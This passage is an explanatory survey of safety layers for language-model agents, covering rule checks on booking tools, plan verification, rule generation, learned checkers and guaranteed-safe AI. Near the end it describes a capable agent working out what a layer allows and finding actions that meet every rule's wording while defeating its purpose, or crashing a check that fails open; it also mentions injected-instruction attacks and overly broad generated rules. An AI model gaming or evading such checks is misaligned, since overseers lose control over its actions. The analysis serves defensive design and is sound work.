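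Rules can also improve an agent's work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Its booking tools accepted any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the booking database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. Four fixed checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. One check, on whether a booking could be cancelled, produced nearly all of the gain and was right in all 161 of its interventions, while another was right only 5% of the time.

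The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests. The airline's policy, by contrast, existed only as text the language model was supposed to follow. Anyone installing an agent therefore needs to know which limits its tools enforce, much as the owner of the burst cooling coil needed to know which interlocks were wired in.

Blocking a tool call is a convenient fallback because it usually leaves things as they were, but it can also leave a task half finished. If an agent has cancelled a passenger's old flight and a rule then blocks the new booking, the passenger has no seat. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking a complete plan before the agent calls any tool, much as a predictive safety filter does. The language model writes the plan in a restricted programming language, and a theorem prover checks that every branch obeys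 the rules and that none gets stuck. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it. If the monitor blocks one, the agent can see from the plan what it could do instead.

The table gives their results with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four language models they tested.

| Tasks | Layer | Completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
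| Airline (50) | None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | $0.32 |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 | $0.34 |
| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | $0.80 |
| Shop (114) | None | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 | $0.38 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | None | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | $0.97 |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 30 | $0.93 |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | $0.43 |

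The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that He and colleagues used to count them. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gain in completed airline and shop tasks is more informative. On file and document tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks under Soteria than with no layer, although without a layer it broke rules in most of the tasks it completed.

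Checking the plan was not enough to keep the agent within the rules, since an agent can depart from its plan. In a separate test on the airline tasks, two other language models with checked plans but no monitor broke rules 12 and 22 times.

### Who writes the rules?

He and colleagues spent a few hours writing rules by hand for each set of tasks, even with a language model producing the first draft. Leaving the whole job to the model can produce faulty rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the airline's and the shop's written policies into rules, then had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One policy told the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, so the agent had no permitted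 action.

Simple automatic checks found these faults without a theorem prover. With the repaired rules, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed the airline's records, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Some faults appear only in use. During development, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations and found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly.

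These errors are easy to make when the policy is vague. In the robot tests, a language model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, it can still be wrong or incomplete.

### Limits to check and harms to judge

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates the two kinds of limit with an assistant that handles email and payments. One of its rules caps what it may send to any recipient in a day:

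amount already sent today + new transfer ≤ cap

If an agent has a spending cap of $500 and has already spent $420, the safety layer permits a payment of $80 and blocks one of $100. Another rule forbids any payment after the user withdraws permission. Software can enforce both rules exactly if it keeps a reliable record and every payment passes through it. It can limit file access in the same way, since a file is either in a permitted folder or not.

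A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can check the recipient exactly, but people describe themselves and others in so many ways that detecting personal data in the text requires a classifier. Any such classifier misses some violations and blocks some harmless messages. Ray shows that for a given classifier and fixed conditions, there is a best possible trade-off between these errors, which no rule using the same information can improve on.

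Many of the harms people fear from language models are even harder to guard against. Comfort is the vaguest limit in heating, but a thermometer measures a usable proxy for it, and the room's equation predicts the effect of each action. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how misleading advice is, or an equation that predicts what a reader will do with it. Of the five conditions that help a safety layer work, a software agent usually has enough time, because a call can wait for its check, and often has a safe state, because the layer can block the call. It most often lacks the constraint model and the measurements.

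Even an exact rule fails if the software lacks the facts the rule refers to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. A typical rule required approval before any deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules could only flag every risky type of action, approved or not. A layer that logged approvals could do much better with the same rules.

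A safety layer that checks one call at a time cannot enforce some rules, even with perfect records. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. The agent has not broken this rule when it proposes a payment, and the layer cannot reverse the payment later if no confirmation comes. Ray proves that a layer that only permits or blocks each call cannot enforce such a rule without also blocking agents that would have complied. Checking a complete plan beforehand helps, provided the agent then follows it.

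### When the checker is also learned

Where a limit needs judgement, designers often use another language model as the judge. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, built a checker that combines such judgements with formal logic. GPT-4o first extracts rules from policy documents. When the protected agent proposes an action, two smaller trained models help to establish the relevant facts, such as whether the user gave consent, and a program checks the rules against those facts. The checker then combines the results, using weights learned from examples, and permits the action if

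estimated safety with the action − estimated safety without it ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user sets. The design borrows from control barrier functions, but without their guarantee. The logical step is exact, while the rules, the facts and the weights all come from learned models. The chiller plants had the same weakness in their check on temperatures and flows.

On recorded web tasks, the checker was right in 90.4% of cases when the attack was on the agent and 91.7% when it was on the websites. It raised false alarms in about 5% of harmless cases, so a user with 200 harmless tasks a day would have about ten stopped. Checking each case took a little over 30 seconds, thousands of times longer than an AgentSpec rule takes. In live use on a software-development site, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% with the checker, so nearly half still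 broke a rule.

A learned checker is therefore useful as an extra filter but a poor substitute for an exact limit. For the email assistant, a designer could have a model look for personal data and use a fixed rule to enforce the approved list of recipients. If the model misses personal data, the email can still go only to people on the list.

### The larger proposal: guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems in general around this kind of guarantee. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

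In the robust layer for the example room, the world model is the room's equation with its range of heat-pump capacities, the specification is the 20 °C limit, and the verifier is the worst-case calculation. Soteria has the same three parts on a small scale. Its world model is a set of contracts stating what each tool requires and returns, its specification is a few dozen formal rules, and its verifier is the theorem prover. If a tool returns something its contract rules out, Soteria aborts the task because the proof no longer applies. Ray regards current guardrails for agents as examples of the guaranteed-safe approach.

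The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Its original plan was to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check other AI agents against mathematical models of the domain they work in, such as an electricity grid.

The most serious objection is that a proof covers only the world model, as the weakened heat pump showed. A booking database is a closed system, so engineers can describe its tools almost completely, but no comparable description exists of how people respond to an essay or how a new molecule behaves in the body. Supporters can answer that the model need not be exact if it includes estimates of its own uncertainty, and that a monitor can hand over to a fallback when observations contradict the model. This works for a room or a power grid, where engineers know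 roughly what can vary. It is much less convincing for an agent with open access to the internet, because the model may leave out the important possibilities.

A similar objection applies to the specification, because somebody has to define harm before a verifier can rule it out. One reply is to start with narrow specifications that people can agree on, such as keeping the grid's frequency within its limits. That is sensible, but such narrow specifications don't support the claim that the approach covers AI systems in general.

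Verification itself may turn out to be the easier part. With one language model, the theorem prover approved 65 of 68 airline plans within nine attempts each, once the planner could build them from parts that had already passed. However, Ray proves that no general method can decide even whether a set of rules is trivial once the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, though a method does exist for spending caps and withdrawn permissions.

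### An agent that can reason about the layer

A heating controller can learn to exploit a gap in its safety layer, as the controllers at the simulated energy site did. It learns this only through training, without any concept of a safety layer. Once training stops, its patterns of behavior stay fixed, and engineers can look for them in its records.

A capable agent can work out what a safety layer allows during a single task, because it may have read the policy, it sees which calls fail, and many layers return the reason. This is often useful. An agent that learns why it cannot cancel a booking can offer the customer something else, and Soteria's good results depend on that ability. But the same ability could lead an agent to an action that satisfies the wording of every rule while defeating the rules' purpose, even if its training never rewarded that action.

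This makes past performance a weaker guide than in heating. Ray shows that error rates measured on recorded runs may not hold once blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. A layer tested with one language model may therefore perform differently with its successor, even if the rules are unchanged.

Exact limits are affected least. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) recommends keeping the rules outside the text that the language model processes, in a separate program that arguments can't influence, and blocking all actions if that program fails. Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through when a check crashed, to avoid needless interruptions. That may be acceptable in an experiment on bookings, but it is a poor choice for an agent that might cause the crash, by accident or otherwise.

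A $500 spending cap works regardless of how well the agent understands it, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. Limiting what the agent can access therefore provides much of the safety, as it did for the learned controllers in real buildings. But these limits also make the agent less useful, because people want agents for tasks that need many tools and few restrictions.
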